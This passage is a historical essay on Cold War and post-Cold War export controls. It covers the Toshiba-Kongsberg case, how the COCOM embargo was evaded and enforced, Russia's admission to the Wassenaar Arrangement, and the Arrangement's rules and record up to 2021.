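The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so Japanese prosecutors charged Toshiba Machine and two executives only over the parts and software that followed. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave the executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year.

The trade ministry's penalty was much heavier. It barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, though it later lifted the ban for China. King's College London values the ban at more than $100 million. The ministry also stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months. The chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned. Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three to five years and extended the time limit to five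 years.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged three Kongsberg officials. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) also describes a proposed Norwegian law that would extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten.

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer and proposed banning all Toshiba imports for up to five years. Toshiba sold about $2.3 billion worth of goods a year in the United States. The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions, arguing that it would be better to work with its allies to improve COCOM. Toshiba's lobbyists insisted that the parent company had known nothing about the sale.

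In August 1987 the CIA told the administration that it had strong but inconclusive evidence against the parent company too, linking Toshiba Corporation to transfers of microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied this, and many American officials wanted to believe the company. One senior Pentagon official argued that the CIA should report only what it could prove in court. By that standard the CIA would leave much smuggling unreported, because intelligence seldom amounts to legal proof.

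The final sanctions were milder than the congressional proposals. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred US government agencies from buying from Toshiba, Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk and its trading company for three years, with exceptions. It also banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, so American shops could still sell Toshiba televisions. Galeev and Sastry's claim that Washington fully banned Toshiba products is therefore wrong.

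### Other ways round the embargo

Toshiba Machine shipped its goods directly to the Soviet Union with false papers. Most illegal traders were more careful and worked through small companies and third countries. They could set up a front company in the West to buy an item as if for its own use, or send the item through a neutral state such as Austria, Sweden or Switzerland.

Galeev and Sastry mention two cases that involved computing, the Bruchhausen semiconductor smuggling of 1977 to 1980 and the diversion of a powerful American VAX computer in 1983. Neither case provoked a response like the one to the Toshiba sale.

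COCOM members tried to track goods after export. Under one procedure, the buyer's government certified the import and later confirmed that the goods had arrived. The buyer sometimes also had to promise not to resell them without permission. But a front company could make that promise and break it, and the seller's government usually had no legal power over the goods after delivery.

The United States was the only member that controlled re-exports, and some other members thought this infringed their sovereignty. If a French or Japanese machine was lawfully exported to a buyer in Vienna, France or Japan did not control its resale. Re-export controls would not have stopped the Leningrad deal, because the machines went there directly and the failure was in licensing the original export.

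Governments were responsible for some of the evasion. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. American officials first refused, then relented because France could supply similar presses, and asked COCOM for an exception. French companies had already exported such presses without consulting COCOM, but France would not admit this. COCOM therefore refused the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the sale even though it had followed the procedure.

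A large Soviet intelligence operation was behind many of these purchases. In 1963 the KGB set up a department to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers doing this work worldwide, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. About 60 worked from a consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 from the embassy in Tokyo. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. That share includes information they gathered openly, so not all of it was stolen or smuggled.

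### Did COCOM slow the Soviet Union down?

COCOM could be worth having even if some restricted goods got through, as long as it delayed Soviet weapons or made them more expensive. Those effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the embargo. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, collects the main estimates.

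Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and he did not estimate how much of the lead was due to the controls, which could be most of it or very little.

Shortly afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. This is good evidence that important technology was getting through. It also implies that the controls could slow the Soviet Union when they were enforced, since otherwise weak enforcement would not have helped it catch up. But we cannot tell from this finding how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without controls.

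Using documents from a source inside the KGB's technology department, the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate that the lead in electronics was two to five years near the beginning of that period. The two estimates presumably measured different things, and they cannot be combined into a single trend.

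Philip Hanson, whose work on Soviet use of Western technology Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. His conclusion is more persuasive than the official estimates because he had no programme to defend, but it does not include an estimate of how many years progress was delayed.

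Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls may have held the Soviet Union back, but they argue that its own economy did so more. Factory managers had to meet production quotas. Introducing a new process took workers and materials away from production, and a manager who missed the quota could expect little reward for the innovation. Factories in different industries had few direct links, so techniques did not spread easily between them. Copying was also slow, and by the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. Hanson found that managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands, the number of turns (three) and the direction.

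Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that ministries and intelligence departments competed for the same foreign machines and often outbid one another. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer.

This evidence explains why stolen technology did not turn the Soviet Union into a rival of the Western computer industry. It is weaker evidence that the embargo made little difference, because the embargo itself could make technology harder to absorb. A factory that buys a machine openly also gets training, spare parts and help with repairs, which a factory with a smuggled machine usually has to do without. The Leningrad shipyard did get a five-year service agreement and visits from the suppliers' technicians, but only because the deal looked legal.

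The argument also applies less to the military, which got first choice of the best engineers and equipment and was reasonably good at innovation. It applies least to a machine that is useful without being copied, so the shipyard could make better propellers without building a machine-tool industry.

Marks gives the controls much more credit, arguing in the 2023 commentary *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that they played a critical role in the West's victory, helped by the Soviet bloc's choice to trade little with the West. One sign Marks offers is that Russia after 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. But a country that could not make good use of new technology would have looked much the same even without an embargo. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that COCOM probably delayed some Soviet military technology, by an unknown amount, in an economy that would have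 lagged anyway.

### How tight was the enforcement?

The Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, so the Leningrad machines were not a rare lapse. Most of the systems could steer three axes, only one above the limit, and Wicken doubts that these did much for Soviet industry. But three orders included systems that could steer five or nine axes.

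The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported in October 1987 that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years. The police also found signs that American companies might have broken the rules. Of the governments concerned, only West Germany's had cooperated with the Norwegian inquiry, and officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed many of the documents.

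Few members had the staff to look for such sales. Wrubel reports that in 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences and Japan had 34 inspectors, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. The American economy was much larger, but Norway's six officials could do little more than read what exporters sent them.

The United States was the member most committed to the embargo, but according to Wrubel, it tolerated its allies' evasions before the Toshiba case because it feared that confronting them might destroy COCOM. That fear was reasonable, since COCOM had no treaty.

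COCOM's reputation for strictness therefore rests on its lists and its veto, but its enforcement was uneven and, in some countries, close to an honour system. Although the Soviet Union was not a member, its buyers could approach companies in member countries, and Kongsberg sold to them for more than a decade without being caught.

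## Ending COCOM and admitting Russia, 1990 to 1996

The Soviet Union was still COCOM's main target in 1990, but by the summer of 1996 Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. To be admitted, Russia had to promise to stop arming Iran. It partly kept that promise for about five years and then withdrew it.

### New worries for an old committee

After Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989, COCOM's members began to relax the embargo. In 1991 they replaced their industrial list with a much shorter one. In 1992 they set up the COCOM Cooperation Forum, where they discussed export controls with Russia and other countries that the embargo had targeted. The forum did not give Russia a vote on COCOM's lists. In *The Reincarnation of COCOM*, a study of why the members replaced the committee, Lipson (1999) sees the forum as a forerunner of the Partnership for Peace, NATO's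 later programme for working with former enemies outside the alliance.

Meanwhile, Iraq had exposed a danger that COCOM did not cover. In *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint* (2005), Lewis, a former American negotiator, recalls that Iraq had bought $40 billion of foreign arms and built the world's fourth-largest army. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that it had also easily obtained Western industrial equipment for its weapons programmes. COCOM had done nothing about these sales because Iraq was not one of its targets.

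President George H. W. Bush responded with two sets of talks. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, discussed restraint in selling arms. The G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, discussed keeping sensitive industrial goods from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. China left the arms talks in 1992, after the United States decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and the talks collapsed. The G7 talks were still unfinished when Bush left office.

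Bill Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, held their first summit in Vancouver in April 1993. The Americans complained about Russian arms sales to Iran, especially of three Kilo-class submarines, and the Russians asked for an end to COCOM's restrictions. American officials saw a possible trade in which Russia would stop arming Iran, and the United States would end the technology embargo and support Russia's membership of a new club that combined Bush's two projects. They assumed the new club would keep COCOM's veto over individual sales.

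### COCOM closes early

When American officials presented the plan to Britain, France and Germany in July 1993, the British praised COCOM for helping to win the Cold War but proposed closing it immediately, with no replacement. The Germans agreed. According to Lewis, the French saved the plan by arguing that an abrupt end might leave gaps in the controls on nuclear, chemical and missile goods. They also warned the Americans not to ask for too much.

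At a meeting in Bonn in September, the Americans presented the allies with a 17-page proposal that kept COCOM's procedures. The allies roundly rejected it as cumbersome and intrusive but agreed to keep negotiating. Russia did not join the talks until two years later, so its membership cannot explain why the new club lacked COCOM's veto over sales. The wider dispute about how strict the rules should be lasted until 1996.

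Lipson found conflicting accounts of who ended COCOM. The American delegation traced the decision to Vancouver, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded it. Lewis's account is consistent with both, since Washington wanted to replace COCOM and Germany was content to end it without a replacement.

On 16 November 1993, in The Hague, the 17 members agreed to close COCOM and create a successor, provisionally called the New Forum. They hoped to have it ready by 31 March 1994. It was not ready, but COCOM closed on that date anyway, apparently without telling its staff whether they would have a role in the successor. The members agreed to keep using COCOM's lists under their own laws, and they let six cooperating countries, including Sweden and Switzerland, into the talks. But each government now decided alone what to license. This interval, which some people called "NoCom",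 lasted more than two years.

The timing of COCOM's closure weakened the American position. Washington had meant to offer Russia both an end to the embargo and membership in the new club. Once COCOM closed, its former members could no longer block each other's sales to Russia, and membership was most of what Washington had left to offer.

### Russia or no club

In January 1994, Russia had announced that it wanted to join. That spring, State Department officials said they would oppose its entry as long as it sold weapons to Iran, though they wanted it to join eventually. "It's everybody's goal to have Russia in the regime," Undersecretary of State Lynn Davis told reporters, according to The Moscow Times' *Arms Sales Criticized*. The allies shared that goal but cared much less about resolving the issue of Iran first.

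The Russians asked why American arms sales to Saudi Arabia and Israel were less destabilising than Russian sales to Iran, and tried several times to link the two. Some Europeans had similar complaints. Germany had refused to sell Leopard tanks to Saudi Arabia, and its diplomats asked whether the United States would respect that refusal and withhold tanks too. The Americans answered that their global security commitments gave them a unique responsibility to supply arms despite foreign objections. Lewis, who was on the American side, thinks this lack of reciprocity damaged the American case.

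In September 1994 Yeltsin promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran once Russia had fulfilled the existing ones. Clinton called this only an agreement in principle. The governments met again in December at Wassenaar, the Dutch town that gave the arrangement its name, and the United States reportedly pressed them to start without Russia. The Europeans refused because they thought the club would be neither effective nor legitimate without such a large arms supplier. They and Japan were ready to admit Russia first and deal with the Iran issue later. A Russian official, Pyotr Litavrin, recalled that Canada sided with the United States and that Britain had some sympathy for their position.

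Founding the club required general agreement. The other governments could not admit Russia over American objections, but they could refuse to start without it, so Washington could keep Russia out only if no club was founded.

### The case for letting Russia in

The European argument was that Russia, if left outside the club, could fill the orders that members turned down. Iran had bought at least $2 billion worth of Russian aircraft, tanks and submarines in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Agrees to Stop Selling Arms to Iran* (1995). The argument was weaker for advanced dual-use goods such as computers, because Russia mainly wanted to buy them.

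American officials also hoped to support reform in Moscow. They believed that the embargo was hindering Russia's efforts to convert arms factories to civilian work and build a market economy. Yeltsin's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, wanted Russia to join what he saw as the civilised community of states, and at Vancouver Yeltsin said that Russia and the United States "are now democratic partners". Membership would reward that attitude and perhaps strengthen it, but Russia could remain a member even if a later government abandoned it.

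Access to Western technology gave applicants a further reason to cooperate. When South Korea joined in 1996, one of its officials said that membership would help it exchange advanced technologies, including supercomputers, with other members. Membership did not entitle a country to such goods, but the expectation of getting them could make a government more willing to accept the conditions for joining.

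Opponents could point to Russia's conduct. In September 1994 the negotiators had agreed that members must have adequate export controls, adhere to the main nonproliferation agreements, and follow responsible policies towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Russia was arming one of those countries, and its export controls were hard to judge from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) notes that the criteria basically relied on members' own statements that they would meet fairly general standards.

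In 1989 J. Michael Cleverley, who had handled COCOM affairs at the US embassy in London, raised another objection, that a committee of thirty or forty countries would struggle to decide everything unanimously. Some scholars advise starting any such agreement with a small group of committed states. Lipson replies that leaving out Russia would have been politically unacceptable and would have opened a serious gap in the controls. This argument is persuasive for arms, but it does not show that Russia also needed a veto over the list of dual-use goods. Russia got a say over both because the founders put arms and dual-use goods in the same club.

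### The Gore-Chernomyrdin understanding

Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin broke the deadlock in Moscow on 30 June 1995 by signing a confidential aide-memoire, a written record of a diplomatic understanding. Much of its text later leaked, and senators quoted it at length in an October 2000 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001).

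Russia promised to sign no new contracts to supply Iran with arms or related technology. It had until 31 December 1999 to complete the deliveries it already owed. It listed these in an annex, which kept it from later passing off new sales as old ones. The list reportedly included tanks, armoured vehicles, torpedoes and the last of the three submarines. A $1 billion sale of nuclear reactors to Iran went ahead despite Gore's objections.

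In return, the United States supported Russia as a founding member of the new club. It also said it was "prepared to take appropriate steps" to spare Russia any penalties under American law for the listed deliveries. It apparently told Russia what arms it had sold to Saudi Arabia since 1992 and planned to sell. Press reports said it also agreed to stop its Middle Eastern customers from passing American weapons to countries on Russia's borders.

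John Barker, a State Department official, told senators in 2000 that the United States had "little direct leverage". It was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in arms sales in exchange for joining a group that would restrict those sales further. Barker was defending the deal, so he had reason to stress how hard it had been to get. But his description fits the order of events, since COCOM had closed 15 months before the deal was signed.

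Russia joined the negotiations in September 1995 along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, and 28 governments agreed that December to found the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their first full meeting, in April 1996, broke down in a dispute with Russia over when members should report a sale that another member had refused. Lelyveld later reported that Russia's admission had nearly ended the group, because Moscow insisted on using other members' denial notifications as leads for its own sales. Many Russians, in turn, suspected the Americans of using export controls to capture Russia's customers. Russia accepted the April text in July, and the Arrangement began with 33 members.

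### How far Russia kept its word

Russia broke the understanding in several ways, mostly on a small scale. It agreed to sell Iran about $200 million worth of arms between 1996 and 1999, according to congressional researchers cited in Arms Control Today's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*. In early 2000, Iran began receiving five transport helicopters that were reportedly not in the annex. Russia also missed the 1999 deadline, asked for an extension, and kept delivering arms after the United States objected.

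For comparison, Moscow and Tehran had signed $2.5 billion worth of arms agreements between 1987 and 1990, by the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman's count. He judged Russia's violations minor and of little military importance. The understanding does not account for the whole fall of more than 90 percent, because Iran was replacing losses from its war with Iraq in the late 1980s, and Cordesman attributed the later drop partly to Iran's shortage of money. American pressure probably also held sales down, since Barker described Russian politicians and commentators complaining about billions in lost business.

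In October 2000, while Gore was running for president, the New York Times published parts of the aide-memoire. Republican senators accused him of secretly promising to ignore a 1992 law, which he had co-sponsored, that required sanctions on countries selling Iran destabilising amounts of advanced weapons. They cited a letter in which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Russians that their sales would have been subject to sanctions without the aide-memoire. Barker said that Albright had meant this as a stern warning, and that a review before the signing had found that none of the listed deliveries would trigger sanctions. Arms Control Today also said that the older contracts did not appear to trigger the law. If so, the assurance about penalties was worth little to Russia, and what it mainly gained was membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

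On 3 November the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, notified Washington that Russia would withdraw from the understanding on 1 December. He blamed the publicity. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) quotes an American official who called this a pretext and said Russia wanted "freedom of action to sell arms". Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, hosted Iran's president the next March and confirmed that Russia would pursue new sales.

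The United States had agreed to admit Russia to the Wassenaar Arrangement in return for a promise that Russia could drop with four weeks' notice. Washington threatened sanctions if Russia signed new contracts, but Russia remained a member, and the Arrangement's founding text has no clause on expulsion.

### Why build a successor at all?

COCOM's members spent more than two years creating a new club almost twice as large. They could instead have let COCOM lapse, as Britain and Germany first proposed, or enlarged it, as NATO later did. Lipson uses this choice to test three theories of international relations.

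Realists argue that states restrict exports together because they fear the same enemy or because a dominant state makes them. This fits COCOM's beginning, and its end after the Soviet collapse, but it does not explain the Wassenaar Arrangement well, because the members of the new club did not agree on an enemy. Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States each kept a list of sensitive destinations. The lists covered 73 countries in total, but only 28 were on all four. American dominance does not explain the Arrangement either, since it lacked the veto that Washington had wanted. Some realists argue that weaker states join institutions to gain a say over the strongest one. Lipson doubts this too, because by the 1990s the United States had few credible ways to punish prosperous allies for staying out.

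Neoliberals see institutions as bargains among self-interested states. Their theory explains why a government that cared little about Iran might still join in the hope of better access to technology. It explains the club's design less well, because the design depends on what problem the members think they have. If each member gains by selling while the others refuse, as in the earlier example of the thermal cameras, the club needs ways to catch cheating. If members only need to agree on a common policy, and nobody gains by departing from it afterwards, monitoring is unnecessary and may cause resentment. American officials thought the problem was cheating, while Europeans thought it was mismatched policies. Neoliberal theory takes such beliefs as given, so it cannot explain why the two sides disagreed.

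Constructivists look at shared norms and the kind of country a government wants to be. Lipson finds this approach the most useful because it helps explain why the founders chose a broad club, open in principle to any state that met its criteria, and why Yeltsin's government wanted to belong. But Lipson admits that constructivists offer no clear advice on how to create a shared understanding where none exists. The theory also explains little about the bargaining that Lewis describes, in which France and Germany protected their commercial interests and Russia held out over Iran for almost two years.

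Lipson nevertheless expected that governments could gradually come to value export controls through membership, and thought this most likely for states like Russia, which seemed willing to cooperate but had weak controls. The following year, Russia withdrew from the Iran understanding, the promise that had gained it admission. One reversal under a new president does not refute the theory, but it shows that four years of membership had done little to secure that promise.

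### China stays outside

China did not become a founding member, although Japan hoped it would and several allies told the United States that the club would be stronger with China in it. In April 1994 the chairman of the talks reportedly had a mandate to discuss China's joining at a later stage. Chinese officials approached Australia, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden about membership. The United States replied to its allies that China could join if it agreed to sell arms only where Washington approved. Without more encouragement from the United States, nobody pressed the case.

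The official American concerns about admitting China were its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan and its failure to meet other membership criteria. Russia had also been arming Iran, but Washington spent two years negotiating terms for Russian entry. In a much later article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Lewis explains that Wassenaar was part of a wider effort to bring the former Soviet bloc into a cooperative order. China, by contrast, was still a small enough producer that the negotiators could dismiss its membership.

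The Americans seem to have expected China's absence to do little harm, while the allies who wanted China in thought its absence would weaken the club. Both groups were more concerned with what their companies could sell in China, and neither planned for the possibility that it might one day make many of the goods on the list. The European and American arms embargoes imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre remained in place, so the argument was about dual-use technology. Even governments that supported the American position on other issues said bluntly that they would not restrict commercial trade with China.

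The allies had agreed to keep Cold War limits until the new club was ready, but high-technology trade with China grew rapidly after 1994. During the negotiations, the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, led a large trade mission there to promote such exports. The United States also tolerated Russian arms sales to China in exchange for Russia's agreement on Iran. The club therefore did not target China, although China was not a member. China could buy whatever each member was willing to license, and it had made the members no promises about its own exports.

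## The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules and its record to 2021

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise each other fairly little. They agree to control the same goods and to report some of their sales and refusals, and each government then decides alone what to export. Western governments had already rejected the strictest rules before Russia joined the talks, although a common explanation for the arrangement's weakness is Russia's admission.

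### What members promise

Members made their promises in the Initial Elements, the founding text they approved in July 1996 and have since amended. They want to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, members do not agree on what makes a sale destabilising or which countries are a concern.

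Members keep one list for munitions and one for dual-use goods. The dual-use list has two annexes, a Sensitive List and a Very Sensitive List, the second of which includes stealth materials and advanced radar. In 2002 more than three quarters of the dual-use items were in neither annex. Members promise "extreme vigilance" over the very sensitive items, but each government decides what that means. The United States, for example, withdrew most licensing exemptions for these goods, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a guide for American exporters.

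What a government has to report depends on the goods:

| Goods | Refused sales | Approved sales |
|---|---|---|
| Basic dual-use items | Totals, twice a year | No report |
| Sensitive and very sensitive items | Each refusal, within 60 days | Totals, twice a year |
| Major weapons and small arms | No set report | Deliveries, twice a year |

A notice about a refused sale of a sensitive item lists the buyer, any middlemen and the stated use, while the totals for approved sales give only the item, quantity and country.

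All these reports concern sales to countries outside the Arrangement. If Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to Russia, a fellow member, it does not have to report the refusal. Without this rule, Russia would have received notices of its own failed purchases, one awkward result of admitting a rival. But the rule also meant that the other members could not rely on the Arrangement's reports to coordinate what they refused to sell to Russia.

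A refusal does not bind the other members. If one of them approves an "essentially identical" sale of a sensitive item within three years of the refusal, it only has to tell the rest within 60 days. The founding text requires only this notice after the approval, although Casey writes that the member must consult the refusing government first. Lipson points out that the notice is useful only if it leads to real consultation before the sale is final.

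Members make all decisions by consensus, and they have no procedure for expelling anyone.

Members also disagree about how firmly the dual-use list binds them. In a footnote to the original text, France and Russia described it as a "reference list" to help governments select goods. France, a founding member of COCOM, shared Russia's reservation for 13 years, until it asked the other members to remove its name from the footnote in 2009. The version in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) attributes the view to Russia and Ukraine.

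### The same computer under the new rules

In 1977 a French company needed every COCOM member's consent to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish steelworks. Under Wassenaar's rules, France would decide alone whether to allow the sale, and it would not have to report its decision because Poland is now a member.

The rules have more effect if the steelworks is in a country outside the club, such as Kazakhstan. Suppose the computer is on the Sensitive List and the United States refused to sell the same model to the same steelworks last year. The company applies to the French government, as it did in 1977. French officials can look up the American refusal, with the buyer's name and the reason. They may discuss it with Washington, but they don't have to. If they approve the sale, they have 60 days to tell the other members, and by then the computer may already be in Kazakhstan. If they refuse,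 they also notify the other members, but this doesn't prevent the next supplier the steelworks approaches from selling.

If the computer were on the basic list, the French officials would know much less. They would have learned of the American refusal as part of a half-yearly total that didn't name the buyer. If they approved the sale, they would not have to report it to Washington.

The United States could still use powers that don't come from the Arrangement. It could try to stop the sale by diplomatic pressure and, if the computer contained enough American technology, refuse permission for the re-export under its own law.

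Each COCOM member could veto exports and changes to the control list. When COCOM's members founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, they gave up the veto over exports but kept the one over the list, which lets a single member block a control.

### Who refused the stronger rules?

American negotiators had wanted a stricter club. Above all, they had wanted to keep the veto over sales, which the West European allies rejected in 1993. Lipson quotes testimony to Congress by Paul Freedenberg, a former American trade official, who predicted that the new organisation would be far less disciplined than COCOM. He blamed the attitudes of the allies, who thought the United States had dominated COCOM.

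The Americans also wanted to name Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, most governments in the talks preferred a general aim that let each member choose its own targets. French and German delegates still opposed naming targets in April 1996. Members later agreed to treat the four as "dangerous countries" where they should prevent arms build-ups, but the founding text does not mention them.

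Another American proposal would have required members to give advance notice of arms sales to regions of concern. France, Germany and Russia were the main opponents. Russia's opposition probably made no difference, because American officials acknowledged that no other government wanted advance notice.

Russia played a larger part in the debate over undercutting. In the dispute that broke up the April 1996 meeting, the other delegations wanted members to report an undercut when they issued the licence. Russia wanted members to report it only after they had completed the sale, when it was too late to object. The United States refused to set up the secretariat until Russia gave way. It could apply this pressure because the club was not yet operating and Russia wanted it to start.

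By December 1999 Russia was an established member. The United States proposed a no-undercut rule, reports on individual exports of every listed item, and much more reporting before export. Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the proposals.

This is the best evidence that admitting Russia weakened the club, but it comes from trade newsletters, since the meetings were confidential. It also does not show whether France, Germany or others would have accepted the proposals. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet once another has objected, so Russia may get more of the blame in the public record than it deserves. In 1999, Lipson named Russia and France as the members most resistant to strengthening the Arrangement.

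An export control club can have a no-undercut rule even with Russia as a member. Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, and GAO found that both expected a member to consult before selling something that another had refused. Wassenaar may differ because of the goods it covers. Members of the other two clubs mostly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles is dangerous. Wassenaar's lists include many goods with large civilian markets, and its members disagree about which buyers are dangerous, so they have more to lose by promising to respect each other's refusals.

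American officials also complained that Russia, like Argentina and Belarus, lacked an effective export control system when it joined some of the clubs. Lax licensing in a large supplier country is a serious gap, but Russia's licensing would presumably have been just as lax if it had stayed outside.

Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, offers a different explanation. He argues that the founders wanted to keep advanced weapons from a few small hostile states and assumed that the great powers no longer competed with one another. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, thinks they also hoped that membership would draw former communist countries towards Western norms. If so, the loose rules and Russia's admission had a common cause, and the rules would have been a poor way to restrain a great power even if Russia had not been a member. Ford's account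 of the club's aims is convincing, but it gives too little weight to trade. The allies resented COCOM's limits on their exports even during the Cold War, when the great powers were plainly competing.

### Late reports

The members did not fully keep even their modest promises. Only half submitted data on dual-use goods in the first exchange of information, in September 1996. Some had warned that they could not be ready in time, and participation was much better the following March.

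GAO's 2002 audit found that members reported their refusals on schedule only about 36 percent of the time. The Arrangement's secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until it had finished entering the notices into a new database, so the figure is rough. GAO did not name the late members, so we cannot tell from its figures whether Russia was worse than the others.

The Arrangement asked for more information than the other clubs. It was the only one of the four with deadlines for reporting refusals, and the only one that expected members to report approved licences. But American officials told GAO that the half-yearly totals were too general to show whether one member had undercut another. GAO had found that reports on some chipmaking equipment were also too general. They did not show what the machines could do or what the buyer wanted them for, so they were of little use in judging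 a country's ability to make chips.

The United States had its own lapses. It took 15 months to adopt all the list changes of December 2000, which the European Union adopted within three. American officials attributed the delay to the need for their regulations to explain the purpose of each change and its effect on exporters. Until every member had introduced a new control, a buyer could look for one that had not. In January 2002 the United States also loosened its computer controls eight months before the members agreed on the same threshold, and several members accused it of acting alone.

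### Early criticism and modest results

In 2001 the U.S. Senate Banking Committee concluded that the Arrangement "arguably is the least effective" of the export control clubs. Its report on a bill to rewrite American export law, *Senate Report 107-10*, says this was mainly because the Arrangement had no rule against undercutting, but also because countries outside it ignored its guidelines. China was advancing quickly in computers and semiconductors, and India was producing high-quality encryption software.

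The committee did not mention Russia in this passage, though the undercutting it complained about can be traced partly to Russia because of the vote-blocking reported in 1999. But its complaint that China and India were important suppliers outside the Arrangement is an argument for admitting more members.

Some Americans were already looking for ways to coordinate controls outside the Arrangement. In April 2001 a study group called for better information exchange, a stronger secretariat and an additional framework for controls with "close allies and friends", in recommendations published by the US government's International Information Programs. That July Kenneth Juster, the US official in charge of dual-use exports, said he was exploring agreements among a few key countries. After the attacks of 11 September, American concern shifted to terrorists, and Casey finds that Congress paid less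 attention to the Arrangement's faults until well into the 2010s.

Russia and the Western members could agree on measures against terrorism. In December 2001 they added a commitment to keep arms and dual-use goods from terrorists. They also agreed on guidelines for exporting shoulder-fired missiles, which can bring down airliners, and State Department officials counted these among the Arrangement's notable achievements. In 2003, after years of debate, members began reporting deliveries of small arms. A former head of the secretariat told GAO that "there have been no spectacular results", but that the situation would be worse without the Arrangement.

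### Spyware, chips and India

In December 2013 members added controls on equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale and on tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run. Britain and France had proposed these controls after European companies were found to have supplied surveillance tools to repressive governments, and Russia did not use its power to block them.

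The main resistance came later, from the technology industry. Security researchers often share details of software flaws with colleagues abroad, and they feared that the new wording would require a licence for this. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed American rules in 2015, Google, Facebook and others objected. The United States held back its rules and asked the other members to narrow the control. This change also required consensus, and in 2017 the members agreed on exemptions for people who report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States did not issue its rules until October 2021.

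For nearly eight years, the government that had pushed hardest for strict common controls did not fully apply one of the controls it had agreed to.

Members could still agree on controls for advanced technology in these years. In 2019 they added to the control list software for designing the masks used to print the most advanced chips, and know-how for finishing the silicon wafers for making them. Russia had been a member for more than twenty years by then, so its membership did not always prevent the list from keeping up with technology.

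India became the 42nd participating state in December 2017. (The Arms Control Association lists all 42 by name; Casey's figure of 48 is a mistake.) Russia supported India's application, and China, which had kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had no vote. India's admission brought in one of the two suppliers that had worried the Senate committee in 2001, but it also gave one more government a veto.

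### A list that outsiders copy

Some non-members follow Wassenaar's controls, so the Senate committee's complaint that outsiders ignored the guidelines was too sweeping, at least in later years. Israel applies the Wassenaar dual-use list in its own export law. Singapore and Taiwan use lists that closely follow the European Union's, which includes Wassenaar's items. All three are important to the trade in advanced technology, and Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The founders considered Taiwan for membership in 1994, but it never joined.

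A government has practical reasons to copy the list. Specialists from dozens of countries have already written the technical definitions, and exporters who trade with Europe or Japan know them. Using the same definitions may also reassure suppliers who worry about diversion.

Copying the list does not commit a government to refuse any particular sale. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan decide on their own licences, as members do, but as non-members they are not entitled to the members' denial notifications. The list has therefore spread further than any common policy on whom to supply. Copying also widens the effect of a veto, because an item that one member keeps off the list may also be missing from the laws of countries that copy it.

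## Russia's vetoes since 2022 and how other members get round them

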